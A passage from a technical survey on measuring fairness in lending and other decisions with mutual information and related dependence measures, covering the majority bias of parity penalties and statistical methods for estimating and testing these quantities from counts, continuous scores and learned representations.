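They chose χ² partly because it suits training on small batches of data and partly because it puts an upper bound on other measures. For example, mutual information in nats is never larger than χ², so a small χ² guarantees a small mutual information. But a small mutual information does not guarantee a small χ². For the lender who refuses everyone in a tiny group and approves everyone else, the mutual information is only 0.0094 bits, while χ² is 1, the highest value possible with two groups.

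This sensitivity also requires the decision to be rare. For the 60/40 lender, χ² shrinks with the smaller group's share almost exactly as mutual information does. Lowy and colleagues prove that no group's approval rate can differ from the pooled rate by more than √χ² divided by the smallest group's share. With a share of 1%, this limit is 4.1, which is useless because two rates can't differ by more than 1. For a yes-or-no decision, the difference for a group with share p is also at most ½√(χ²/p), which is 0.203 here. The actual difference is 0.198.

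Maximal correlation is the largest correlation achievable by transforming the decision and the sensitive attribute. With two groups, its square equals χ². The lemma stating this in Lowy and colleagues omits the square, which must be a mistake, since for the 60/40 lender with equal groups, χ² is 0.04 and the maximal correlation is 0.2.

Kernel measures use a function, the kernel, to rate how similar two predictions are. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses it to compare two groups' distributions directly. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses it to compare the joint distribution with the product of its margins. For yes-or-no decisions and the simplest kernel, MMD is the parity gap and HSIC is the squared covariance between decision and group, both coded as 0 and 1.

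Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, proposed another direct comparison of two groups in December 2025. For prediction distributions P and Q, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is

D_CS(P;Q) = −log [ (Σ P·Q)² / (Σ P² · Σ Q²) ],

with integrals instead of sums for continuous scores. The next table compares all these measures. The first three columns of values are for the 60/40 lender, and the last is for selection rates of 2% and 1% in equal groups.

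| Measure | Smaller group 50% | Smaller group 10% | Smaller group 1% | Rates of 2% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, bits | 0.029 | 0.0105 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| χ² | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| HSIC, simplest kernel | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | 0.000004 | 0.000006 |
| MMD, simplest kernel | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, nats | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.0001 |

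MMD and the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence don't depend on group sizes, which is an advantage when a group is small. HSIC handles small groups worst, because it squares a covariance that already shrinks as the group gets smaller. The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is close to zero for selection rates of 2% and 1%, because it depends on the angle between the two distributions, and 2% selected with 98% rejected points in nearly the same direction as 1% with 99%.

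Part of Liu and colleagues' argument for their measure is that it is "tighter" than KL divergence. They prove that for two normal distributions, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is never larger than the KL divergence in either direction. The smaller value is not a stronger guarantee, because this inequality means that a limit on the KL divergence also limits the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, but a lender who limits only the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence could still have a larger KL divergence.

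Kernel measures of scores have a different weakness, which is that the usual kernels treat nearby scores as almost identical. Suppose every score in group a is an even number of thousandths and every score in group b is an odd number, with otherwise similar distributions. MMD would be close to zero, but anyone could read a person's group from the last digit, and the mutual information would be 1 bit if the groups were the same size. Mutual information is the safer measure if someone might exploit such a pattern, but MMD is more sensible if the lender only ever applies an ordinary cut-off.

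### Whose outcomes a parity penalty favours

A limit on dependence keeps the groups' approval rates close together but doesn't specify what the common rate should be. Lei and colleagues show that a model trained to make as few errors as possible will tend to adopt the majority group's rate.

For example, if the lender with 1,000 applicants knows who would repay but must approve the same share of both groups, it makes the fewest mistakes by approving 60% of each, the repayment rate of the majority, group a. Each percentage point below that adds six mistakes among the 600 people in group a and removes only four among the 400 in group b. If the group sizes were reversed, it would choose 20%, group b's repayment rate.

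Lei and colleagues prove this for any group with more than half the population, assuming that features and group together determine the outcome, and then relax that assumption. They also consider limited dependence. If the majority's share is ½ + δ and the mutual information is at most I nats, the average distance between the groups' decision distributions and the majority's outcome distribution is at most

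(½ + 1/(4δ)) · √(2I).

At 0.01 bits of mutual information, the bound is 0.16 for a majority of 80% but 0.65 for a majority of 55%, which guarantees very little. The paper also proves a similar bound for each group separately, not just on average, which directly limits differences in rates. It describes the bias under mutual information as weaker, but proves only that the guarantee is weaker.

Their experiments used samples in which one group made up 80%. They trained neural networks without a penalty, with a penalty on the parity gap, and with that penalty plus a method that reweights the groups during training to prepare for the least favourable mix. The table gives the share of each group that the model predicted would reoffend (COMPAS) or have a high income (Adult).

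| Group | No penalty | Parity penalty | Penalty and reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, not white (80%) | 54.0% | 53.7% | 38.4% |
| COMPAS, white (20%) | 25.3% | 51.0% | 37.5% |
| Adult, men (80%) | 26.0% | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| Adult, women (20%) | 7.7% | 22.7% | 15.4% |

The parity penalty barely changed the majority's predictions, while the minority's shifted until they nearly matched the majority's. Whether this hurts the minority depends on the decision. Women in the Adult data received three times as many favourable predictions as before, whereas the model flagged twice as many white defendants as before and almost as many of the others. Reweighting brought both groups to an intermediate rate and lowered accuracy by less than one further percentage point.

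A mutual-information penalty had a similar effect on a model trained to predict sex from photographs of celebrities, with people grouped by whether they had blond hair (80%) or another hair colour. The share of non-blond people whom the model classified as women rose from 57.3% to 98.8%, while accuracy over the whole sample hardly changed. An auditor who checked only overall accuracy and parity would have missed this change.

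The bias also affects organisations that train a model together. Lei and colleagues divided records from the Adult dataset among four participants, so that women made up 80% of one participant's records and 20% of each of the others'. With a parity penalty, the jointly trained model was 74.8% accurate for the first participant, compared with 79.0% for a fair model trained on that participant's records alone. Reweighting raised the joint model's accuracy for that participant to 79.3%.

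Choosing another measure of dependence would not remove this bias towards the majority, which comes from counting every person's error equally. All the measures impose the same condition when they equal zero. Calculating mutual information with equal group weights would protect small groups from large gaps, but removing the bias also requires reweighting the errors.

### The case for and against mutual information

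For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, there is little reason to prefer mutual information to the parity gap. The gap is easier to understand, shows which group is worse off and doesn't shrink when one group is small. The ratio of selection rates is a useful addition when few people are selected.

The case for mutual information is much stronger for scores and representations, where one limit on mutual information covers every cut-off and every later decision. χ² and maximal correlation share this advantage, because further processing of the data cannot increase them either. But they lack the chain rule, which lets an auditor split the dependence on sex and race into exact parts, or work out how independence, separation and sufficiency constrain one another. Someone who needs only a limit on later decisions could reasonably choose χ² instead, since a limit on χ² also limits mutual information.

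The main practical objection is that the limit has to be very small. To guarantee a parity gap of at most 5 percentage points using Pinsker's inequality, mutual information must be no more than 0.0018 bits if the two groups are the same size, and no more than 0.00007 bits if one group makes up 1% of the population. An auditor relying on this guarantee must be able to distinguish these values from zero.

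## Estimation from counts of decisions by group

An auditor sees a lender's decisions about a limited number of applicants, not its true approval rates. The simplest estimate of mutual information, called the plug-in estimate, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. It suits decisions with a few possible values, but not scores or learned representations, which take too many values to tabulate. The plug-in estimate is too high on average, and the error matters most when the true value is near zero.

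### The plug-in estimate

The auditor first counts the applicants in each combination of group and decision. Multiplying a cell's row total by its column total and dividing by n, the number of applicants, gives its expected count under independence. The estimate is then

Î(Ŷ;A) = Σ (observed count / n) × ln(observed count / expected count).

For the lender with 1,000 applicants, the calculation is:

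| | Observed | Expected | ln(observed/expected) | Contribution, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, approved | 300 | 252 | +0.174 | +0.0523 |
| Group a, refused | 300 | 348 | −0.148 | −0.0445 |
| Group b, approved | 120 | 168 | −0.336 | −0.0404 |
| Group b, refused | 280 | 232 | +0.188 | +0.0527 |

The contributions add up to 0.0201 nats, or 0.029 bits. An empty cell contributes nothing.

### Why a fair lender gets a positive estimate

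Suppose a lender approves or rejects each of 100 applicants, 50 from each group, by tossing a fair coin. The true mutual information between group and decision is zero, but the estimate is zero only if both groups get the same number of approvals, which has a probability of 8%. Otherwise the estimate is positive, whichever group got more approvals. Since the estimate is never negative, the errors can't cancel out over many audits.

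The size of this bias follows from the formula I(Ŷ;A) = H(Ŷ) + H(A) − H(Ŷ,A). Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of a sample is on average lower than the true entropy. For a quantity with K possible values, the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. With k possible decisions and m groups, the joint entropy has the largest shortfall because there are km combinations. Combining all three, as Bâ (2026) does in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives

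bias ≈ (km − 1)/(2n) − (k − 1)/(2n) − (m − 1)/(2n) = (k − 1)(m − 1)/(2n) nats.

The Miller–Madow correction subtracts this amount from the plug-in estimate. It can make a large difference when dependence is weak. In Bâ's example of a motor insurer with three age classes and four claim classes, the true mutual information is 0.0097 nats and the bias with 100 customers is 0.03 nats, three times as much. Bâ recommends the correction for samples of up to 200 and considers either estimate acceptable for samples of 500 or more. That advice seems too relaxed for weak dependence, since the bias with 500 customers is still 0.006 nats, more than 60% of the true value.

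The correction removes most of the average error but none of the scatter, and it often gives negative values, which mutual information cannot take. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, about 68% of corrected estimates are negative when the lender is fair. Replacing them with zero would bring back part of the bias.

The formula also assumes that most cells contain plenty of people. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the correction to tables from neural networks. It subtracted only 0.114 bits on average in well-filled tables but 3.7 bits in sparse ones, and one corrected value was −3.2 bits. Three more elaborate corrections also failed in sparse tables, but their errors were less obvious.

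For separation, the auditor needs I(Ŷ;A|Y), and the bias grows with the number of outcome classes, c. Xu gives it as

bias ≈ c(k − 1)(m − 1)/(2n) nats.

The extra factor arises because each outcome class has its own table. The estimate for a class with n_y people has a bias of (k − 1)(m − 1)/(2n_y), and the class has weight n_y/n in the average, so it adds (k − 1)(m − 1)/(2n) to the total whatever its size. The formula requires that every combination of decision and group can occur with every outcome. It applies to counts of definite decisions, not directly to the predicted probabilities that some training methods average over small batches.

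One of Xu's data sets has about 2,500 people, 20 occupations and 9 groups, so a table of recorded occupation, predicted occupation and group has 3,600 cells. The formula gives a bias of 0.61 nats (0.88 bits) even for a classifier that satisfies separation. That figure is unreliable because the table has more cells than people. A larger version of the data has 576,000 people, which reduces the bias to 0.0026 nats.

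### The G-test

An auditor also needs to know how far above zero an estimate can be by chance. The G-test answers this by comparing two explanations of the observed table. If any joint distribution is allowed, the one that makes the table most probable has the observed frequencies as its probabilities. If decisions must be independent of group, the best choice is the product of the observed margins. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is nÎ, and the test uses twice this value:

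G = 2nÎ, with Î in nats.

If decisions are independent of group, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (k − 1)(m − 1) degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of that many squared standard normal variables. Its average equals the number of degrees of freedom, so Î averages (k − 1)(m − 1)/(2n), which is again the bias. In Bâ's simulation of independent two-by-two tables, G averaged 1.05 with 50 people and 1.00 with 500. The theoretical average is 1.

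*On the use of Mutual Information for Testing Independence* (Marinescu and Balcau, 2025) reports that Karl Pearson's original test of 1900 used km − 1 degrees of freedom, and that Ronald Fisher corrected this two decades later. For eight groups and a yes-or-no decision, the mistake would raise the 5% threshold for G from 14.1 to 25.0, so auditors would miss many real disparities.

Dividing the threshold for G by 2n gives a threshold for the estimate. The table shows the average and the threshold for a fair process with yes-or-no decisions.

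| Audit | Average estimate | Significant at 5% above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 2 groups | 0.0050 nats (0.0072 bits) | 0.0192 nats (0.0277 bits) |
| 1,000 people, 2 groups | 0.0005 nats (0.0007 bits) | 0.0019 nats (0.0028 bits) |
| 1,000 people, 8 groups | 0.0035 nats (0.0050 bits) | 0.0070 nats (0.0101 bits) |
| 10,000 people, 8 groups | 0.0004 nats (0.0005 bits) | 0.0007 nats (0.0010 bits) |

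An organisation that sets a limit of 0.01 bits and audits 1,000 people in eight groups would fail a perfectly fair process about 5% of the time.

The same estimate of mutual information can be weak or very strong evidence of dependence, depending on the sample size. For the lender who approves 60% of one group and 40% of another of equal size, the estimate is 0.0201 nats. With 100 applicants, G is 4.0, just above the threshold of 3.84. One fewer approval in the favoured group would lower G to 3.3, which is not significant. With 1,000 applicants and the same approval rates, G is about 40, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

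Subtracting the bias from the estimate doesn't change the result of the test, as long as the auditor lowers the threshold by the same amount. Bâ warns that the uncorrected estimate leads to too many false alarms, but shows in the next passage that the chi-squared threshold already allows for the bias.

Mutual information summarises every disparity in one number, so a test of all groups at once can miss a large disparity between two of them. The test's threshold has to allow for chance variation in all the groups. Suppose that, among 1,000 people in eight equal groups, a lender approves 61% of one group, 39% of another and half of each of the others. G is 12.2, below the threshold of 14.1 for eight groups. An auditor who had decided in advance to compare only the first two groups would get the same G, but the threshold would be 3.84.

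### Sparse tables and the permutation test

The chi-squared approximation is least reliable for small samples and sparse tables, according to *Bayesian Network Structure Learning with Permutation Tests* (2011). A permutation test avoids this approximation. The auditor keeps the decisions fixed, shuffles the group labels at random, recalculates the mutual information, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose mutual information is at least as high as in the original data. Under independence, every assignment of labels to decisions is equally likely, so the test is valid for any sample size.

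For example, suppose a company approves 10 of 20 applicants and refuses all four members of group b. G is 6.6, and the chi-squared approximation gives a p-value of 0.01. But group b gets either no approvals or four, which is equally extreme, in 8.7% of all possible reassignments of the group labels, so the evidence is much weaker than the G-test suggests.

For conditional mutual information, the auditor shuffles labels only among people with the same recorded outcome. Shuffling a large data set thousands of times is slow, so *Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018) draws random tables with the same margins instead. In its example, four two-by-two tables replace 50,000 flight records.

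Bootstrapping, which resamples the data with replacement, is not a safe substitute. *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors* (2026) simulated the related problem of testing which of two variables has more mutual information with an outcome. With 20 records, a bootstrap test gave false alarms only 1.4% of the time, which made it poor at detecting real differences. A likelihood-ratio test gave false alarms in 10–18% of small samples, while a permutation test kept its intended error rate. For large, sparse tables, another option is the test in *A Normal Test for Independence via Generalized Mutual Information* (Zhang and Zhang, 2022), which doesn't require the auditor to know how many groups and decisions there are.

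### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail near zero

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For mutual information, the standard error is approximately the standard deviation of ln(observed/expected) across all applicants, divided by √n. If decisions are exactly independent of group, the true log ratio is zero in every cell, so the formula gives a standard error of zero.

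Marinescu and Balcau explain this by noting that mutual information is at its minimum, where its slope is zero, when decisions and group are independent. Small errors in the observed frequencies therefore affect the estimate almost entirely through their squares. Sums of squares have a skewed distribution rather than the bell-shaped one that ordinary confidence intervals assume.

Real samples don't match independence exactly, so the formula still produces an interval, but its coverage is wrong. For small estimates, the standard error is about √(2Î/n), so the interval excludes zero only if G is above 4 × 1.96², or about 15.4. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, G exceeds this in fewer than 1 in 10,000 audits of a fair lender, so the interval contains the true value, zero, far more often than the intended 95% of the time. With 20 groups, G exceeds it in about 70% of such audits, so the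 interval contains zero only about 30% of the time.

For the 60/40 lender with 100 applicants, the interval runs from −0.019 to 0.059 nats. It includes zero, although the G-test rejects independence, and negative values, which mutual information cannot take. More advanced methods can have the same difficulty. For example, *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) derives intervals that also require a variance above zero.

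*Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) gives intervals that are valid for any distribution and sample size, but they are too wide for this purpose. In a simulation with 100,000 records and a true value of 0.105 bits, the simplest version ran from −0.047 to 0.256 bits. A refined version ran from 0.053 to 0.157 bits, which is still about 15 times as wide as the best possible interval.

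### Showing that a lender is nearly fair

Almost any lender will pass a G-test if the sample is small enough, so a non-significant result is not evidence of fairness. In a very large sample, even a trivial disparity is statistically significant. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, make both points and recommend an equivalence test instead. The auditor chooses a tolerance in advance and initially assumes that the disparity is at least that large. The lender passes only if the data are strong enough to reject this assumption.

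For two groups, one can apply the test to the parity gap, whose standard error doesn't vanish when the gap is zero. Suppose a lender approves 51% of one group and 49% of another of equal size, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The lender passes at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap is between −5 and 5 percentage points.

| Applicants | G | Independence rejected? | 90% interval for the gap | Gap shown to be under 5 points? |
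|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | No | −3.2 to 7.2 points | No |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | Yes | 0.4 to 3.6 points | Yes |

The larger audit shows both that the lender's decisions depend on group and that the dependence is small. The upper limit of 3.6 points corresponds to about 0.0010 bits of mutual information. The smaller audit shows neither, and Huang and Hooker would record it as "insufficient information", a third verdict besides pass and fail.

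*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) also uses a tolerance, but its formal test starts by assuming that the disparity is within it, to protect firms from false accusations. The starting assumption matters most when data are scarce. A firm with very few records will hardly ever fail this test, but it will rarely pass one that starts by assuming the disparity exceeds the tolerance. The paper's test suits a regulator who wants to prove a violation, but only a test with the opposite assumption can support a claim of near-fairness.

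Tables with more groups need a different measure. *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables* (Ostrovski, 2026) measures the distance from independence by dividing each observed frequency by the one expected under independence, subtracting 1, and taking the root mean square over all cells. Its test treats a table as approximately independent if this distance plus 1.645 standard errors is below the tolerance. The test avoids the problem with ordinary intervals because it has to be accurate when the distance equals the tolerance, where the standard error is positive, rather than when the distance is zero.

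Ostrovski also calculated the smallest tolerance that gives a truly independent process a 90% chance of passing. For a yes-or-no decision with equal probabilities and four equal groups, this tolerance is 0.12 with 1,000 people and 0.038 with 10,000. In this balanced case, mutual information in nats is about half the squared distance, so these tolerances correspond to 0.010 and 0.0010 bits. The test accepts independence too easily when a group or decision is rare. In simulations with a tolerance of 0.2, one version wrongly accepted it in up to 13% of samples instead of 5%.

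### Crossed attributes

Combining attributes makes all these problems worse. According to *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), some European audits may have to cover several thousand groups. Even with 1,024 groups, the number defined by ten yes-or-no attributes, the bias formula gives 0.051 nats (0.074 bits) for 10,000 people and a yes-or-no decision, so a perfectly fair lender would appear more than twice as unfair as the 60/40 lender.

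Testing each group separately doesn't solve the problem, because 1,024 tests at the 5% level would produce about 51 false alarms even for a fair lender, and many groups are too small to test at all. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated when a group is too small for their test. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse at least nine members of a group of 10 before the test can find a disadvantage. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, the group must have at least 35 members, and in a group of 35 the lender must refuse all of them.

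One remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number of imaginary people, α, to every cell. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, give the smoothed probability as

(count + α) / (n + kmα).

Smoothing makes every group's approval rate well defined, but in small groups the estimated rate depends mostly on α. With yes-or-no decisions, a group with no data gets an approval rate of 50%, so the estimate can miss the worst-treated group entirely. Smoothing can also create disparities. If a lender approves 5% of all applicants but nobody in a group of four, setting α to 1 gives that group a rate of 17%, while large groups stay near 5%.

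*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) points out that a smoothed estimate doesn't show how reliable it is. A Bayesian version shows this by treating the imaginary people as prior information and calculating a range of plausible values. In a simulation where one of six groups made up 5% of the data, the Bayesian estimate was more accurate than simple smoothing or the bootstrap at every sample size. Ferrara and colleagues use a similar method whenever a cell has fewer than 30 people.

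An auditor can also reduce the bias by pooling groups, for instance into two age bands instead of ten, so that each cell contains more decisions. By the data-processing inequality, pooling can lower the true mutual information but never raise it, so it may hide a disparity. Pooling the age bands would completely hide the disparity at the company that hired only younger women and older men.

A statistical model can pool data partially, using similar groups to improve the estimate for each one. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) found that a hierarchical logistic regression of this kind gave more stable estimates than raw counts, particularly when data were very sparse. The drawback is that the model assumes groups resemble each other. It pulls a small group's estimate toward the others even when the group's treatment differs from what its sex, race and age would separately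 suggest, although finding such groups is the main reason for crossing attributes.

Measuring each attribute separately and adding up the results gives the correct total if the attributes are independent of each other, both overall and among people with the same decision. Molina and Loiseau, who use the same conditions for a different measure of unfairness, say that these conditions almost never hold by chance. The hiring company shows why both are necessary, because sex and age are independent among all its applicants, but sex determines age band among the people it hires.

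Larger samples require none of these assumptions, but they may have to be very large. Reducing the bias for 1,024 groups to 0.001 nats takes more than 500,000 people. A random sample needs about 35,000 people to include 35 from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. An auditor can reach 35 with a smaller sample by deliberately sampling more people from small groups, but must then weight each group by its share of the population. Audits of separation and sufficiency also need recorded outcomes, which *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* describes as typically costly to collect, and nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

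## Estimation for continuous scores and learned representations

Counting works for decisions because each decision occurs many times in the data. A numerical score, however, may be different for every applicant. If it is, each score in the sample belongs to one person and so identifies that person's group perfectly. The plug-in estimate then equals H(A), the highest value possible, even if the lender assigned the scores at random. To get a sensible estimate, an auditor has to pool people with similar scores, and the result depends on what counts as similar.

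### Bins

The most direct approach is to group the scores into bins and count the people in each one. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show that the mutual information of continuous quantities is the least upper bound of the values obtained from all possible binnings. Coarse bins can therefore hide dependence, but fine bins increase the upward bias of count-based estimates.

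In the earlier example, two groups of equal size both have an average test score of 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in group a and 20 in group b. The mutual information between score and group is 0.134 bits. The table shows what an auditor with 1,000 test results would find on average.

| Bins | True value after binning, bits | Average estimate, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2, split at 50 | 0 | 0.001 |
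| 4, split at 30, 50 and 70 | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| 100, equally full | 0.13 | about 0.20 |
| One for each person | 0.13 | about 1 |

Dividing the scores into four bins underestimates the mutual information, and using a hundred bins overestimates it by about 50%. A company that wanted its scores to look fair could use two bins and report a value near zero.

Binning is even less useful for a learned representation Z. If Z has ten dimensions and the auditor divides each into four bins, the table has more than a million cells for each group. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues note in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

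### Nearest neighbours

The method of Kraskov and colleagues (2004) replaces fixed bins with neighbourhoods that are small where the data are dense and large where they are sparse. The original version handles two continuous quantities, and later ones also handle a categorical attribute. In one of these, the auditor picks a small number k and finds the distance from each person's score to the k-th nearest score in the same group. If m people from all groups lie within that distance, k/m estimates that group's share of people with similar scores. Dividing this by the group's overall share, taking the logarithm and averaging over everyone gives the mutual information, apart from a correction for small numbers.

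According to *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (2014), nearest-neighbour estimation is widely considered the leading method for continuous data, but mutual information quickly becomes harder to estimate as the number of dimensions grows. In a representation with dozens of numbers, even a person's nearest neighbour may be quite unlike them. In *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020) also consider such methods too slow for a fairness penalty, which must be recalculated at every step of training. Neither problem matters much in an audit of a single score.

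### Training a classifier to predict group

In their earlier paper on fairness measures for regression, Steinberg and colleagues start from the form of mutual information that averages log [P(a|s)/P(a)]. They estimate P(a|s) with a classifier, a model that predicts a person's group from their score. Let ρ(a|s) be the probability that the classifier gives to group a for someone with score s. If n_a of the n people belong to group a, the estimate is

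Î(S;A) = (1/n) Σᵢ log [ρ(aᵢ|sᵢ) / (n_aᵢ/n)],

where aᵢ and sᵢ are the group and score of person i. For example, if someone's group makes up 50% of applicants and the classifier gives it a probability of 60%, that person contributes log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.263 bits. The classifier must minimise a penalty such as log loss, not just the number of wrong guesses.

Separation and sufficiency require two more classifiers, one that predicts group from the outcome and one that uses both outcome and score:

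Separation: Î(S;A|Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ log [ρ(aᵢ|yᵢ,sᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ|yᵢ)]

Sufficiency: Î(Y;A|S) = (1/n) Σᵢ log [ρ(aᵢ|yᵢ,sᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ|sᵢ)]

The separation formula measures how much adding the score improves a prediction of group from the outcome. The sufficiency formula measures how much adding the outcome improves a prediction of group from the score. Steinberg and colleagues normalise the three estimates by H(A), H(A|Y) and H(A|S), estimating the last two as the classifiers' average log loss. The method needs no access to the model behind the scores, so it also works for human decisions.

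Its accuracy depends on the classifier. For a person outside the training data, the logarithm in the first formula splits into two parts:

log [ρ(a|s)/P(a)] = log [P(a|s)/P(a)] − log [P(a|s)/ρ(a|s)].

Averaged over the population, the first part is I(S;A). The second is the KL divergence of the true probabilities from the classifier's, averaged over scores, which is never negative. Apart from a small error in the group shares, the expected estimate is therefore the true value minus this average divergence, so errors in the classifier's probabilities lower the estimate. On the classifier's own training data, the estimate can instead be too high, because a flexible classifier can memorise people's groups.

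The test scores with equal averages show how large the error can be. Ordinary logistic regression on the score assumes that the odds of belonging to group b either rise or fall steadily as the score increases. Here they rise in both directions from 50, so the best such model gives everyone a probability of 50%, and the estimate is zero instead of 0.134 bits. Adding the squared score as an input fixes this, because the log odds for two normal distributions are a quadratic function of the score. An estimate near zero can therefore mean either that the score is fair or that the classifier is poor. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart and suggest looking at plots, which works only with few dimensions.

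Estimates of separation and sufficiency can be too low or too high, because errors in the numerator's classifier lower them and errors in the denominator's classifier raise them. An auditor can't detect these errors by checking the estimates against the chain-rule equation that links the three criteria. The classifiers' probabilities cancel in the sum, so the unnormalised estimates satisfy the equation even if all the classifiers are bad.

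### A simulation with four kinds of scores

Steinberg and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated people, each with a 70% chance of belonging to the first of two groups. They drew outcomes uniformly between −10 and 10 and made mock predictions by adding normally distributed noise to each outcome. In three of the four experiments, they introduced a difference between the groups. Their classifiers were logistic regressions with non-linear inputs. They used 10-fold cross-validation, which trains a classifier on nine tenths of the data, applies it to the remaining tenth, and repeats this until each person has been held out once.

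| Difference between groups | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.003 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| Average score | 0.271 | 0.890 | 0.847 |
| Average outcome | −0.015 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Variance of scores only | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.258 |

These values are normalised and have no unit. Since H(A) is 0.881 bits, the independence values of 0.271 and 0.082 correspond to about 0.24 and 0.07 bits. The last row is the best argument for the method, because comparing average scores would show no disparity there.

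Steinberg and colleagues call the small negative values numerical artefacts and note that they disappear if the classifiers predict groups for their own training data. Such values are also expected in theory for a fair score, since the true value is zero and an imperfect classifier can only lower the estimate. Using the training data would hide them but bias the estimate upward.

The method can distinguish these four cases in the simulation, but the paper gives no true mutual information to compare the values with, so the simulation doesn't show how accurate they are.

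The paper also tries a simpler measure, the average ratio of the two groups' score densities, which should be 1 if scores are independent of group. The average was 1.033 when the groups did not differ and 1.167 when their variances were unequal. A single person with a tiny probability in the denominator can dominate this average, and with more than two groups the auditor needs a ratio for every pair.

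To use the estimate as a training penalty, Steinberg and colleagues later replaced logistic regression with least squares, which has a direct solution and so avoids a second round of training inside each step. The choice of inputs still matters, because least squares on the score alone would also give an estimate of zero for the test scores with equal averages.

### Continuous sensitive attributes

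A classifier needs categories, so it can't predict exact age or income. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) replaces the classifiers for separation with two linear regressions. One predicts A from the outcome and the prediction, and the other predicts A from the outcome alone. The paper treats the errors of each regression as normally distributed, which gives a probability density for each person's actual age or income. These densities replace ρ in the separation formula. The paper's formula for the second regression uses the prediction instead of the outcome, but this must be a mistake, because that version would measure sufficiency.

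On the data used to fit the regressions, the whole calculation reduces to

Î(Ŷ;A|Y) = log (σ₂/σ₁),

where σ₁ is the typical error of the regression with both inputs and σ₂ that of the regression on the outcome alone. The estimate is positive only if adding the prediction reduces the error of a straight-line fit. Suppose an insurer charges the youngest and the oldest drivers more than everyone else. Price would then reveal a lot about age, but a straight line through the data could be flat and the estimate zero.

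Xi and Yu tested the measure on 5,000 simulated people, using a model that predicts how high each person can jump. For gender, where both methods apply, the classifier estimate was 0.157 nats and the regression estimate was 0.089 nats, assuming natural logarithms. Reweighting the training data to improve separation lowered them to 0.008 and 0.002 nats. For age, the regression estimate fell from 0.124 to 0.003 nats. Xi and Yu conclude from the parallel declines that their measure correctly evaluates violations of separation. That conclusion is too strong, because the two estimates match only in the direction of change, and there is no true value to check either against.

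### Lower bounds from neural networks

Estimators for learned representations usually maximise a variational bound, a formula that contains an adjustable function and is always on one side of the true value when that function is exact or, for some formulas, whatever the function is. Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the inequality

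I(Z;A) ≥ E_joint[f(Z,A)] − ln E_ind[exp f(Z,A)], in nats.

Here E_joint is an average over real people, and E_ind is an average over artificial pairs that combine one person's representation with another person's group. The function f is a neural network trained to make the right side as large as possible. The right side is largest, and equals the left, when f is the log of the ratio of the joint probability to the product of the marginal probabilities. For the 60/40 lender with equal groups, using the decision in place of Z, this f gives 0.020 nats. Halving f gives 0.015 nats, and f = 0 gives zero.

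InfoNCE, a related method, compares each person's actual group with the groups of everyone in the sample. Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, use it as a fairness measure, although they call it MINE:

Î(Z;A) = (1/n) Σᵢ log [ exp g(zᵢ,aᵢ) / ((1/n) Σₖ exp g(zᵢ,aₖ)) ].

For a categorical attribute, the InfoNCE estimate is the classifier method in another form. The inner sum depends only on how many people belong to each group. If we set ρ(a|z) = (n_a/n) exp g(z,a) / Σ_b (n_b/n) exp g(z,b), the formula becomes the average of log [ρ(aᵢ|zᵢ)/(n_aᵢ/n)], so an InfoNCE estimate has the same weakness as a classifier estimate.

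Adversarial training leads to the same bound. An adversary that predicts A from Z has an average log loss L of at least H(A|Z) on new data, so

I(Z;A) ≥ H(A) − L.

Training the representation to increase the adversary's loss lowers this bound. Kang and colleagues write out what the bound omits. If q(a|ŷ) is the adversary's probability for group a given the model's output, then

I(Ŷ;A) = H(A) + E[log q(A|Ŷ)] + E[log (P(A|Ŷ)/q(A|Ŷ))].

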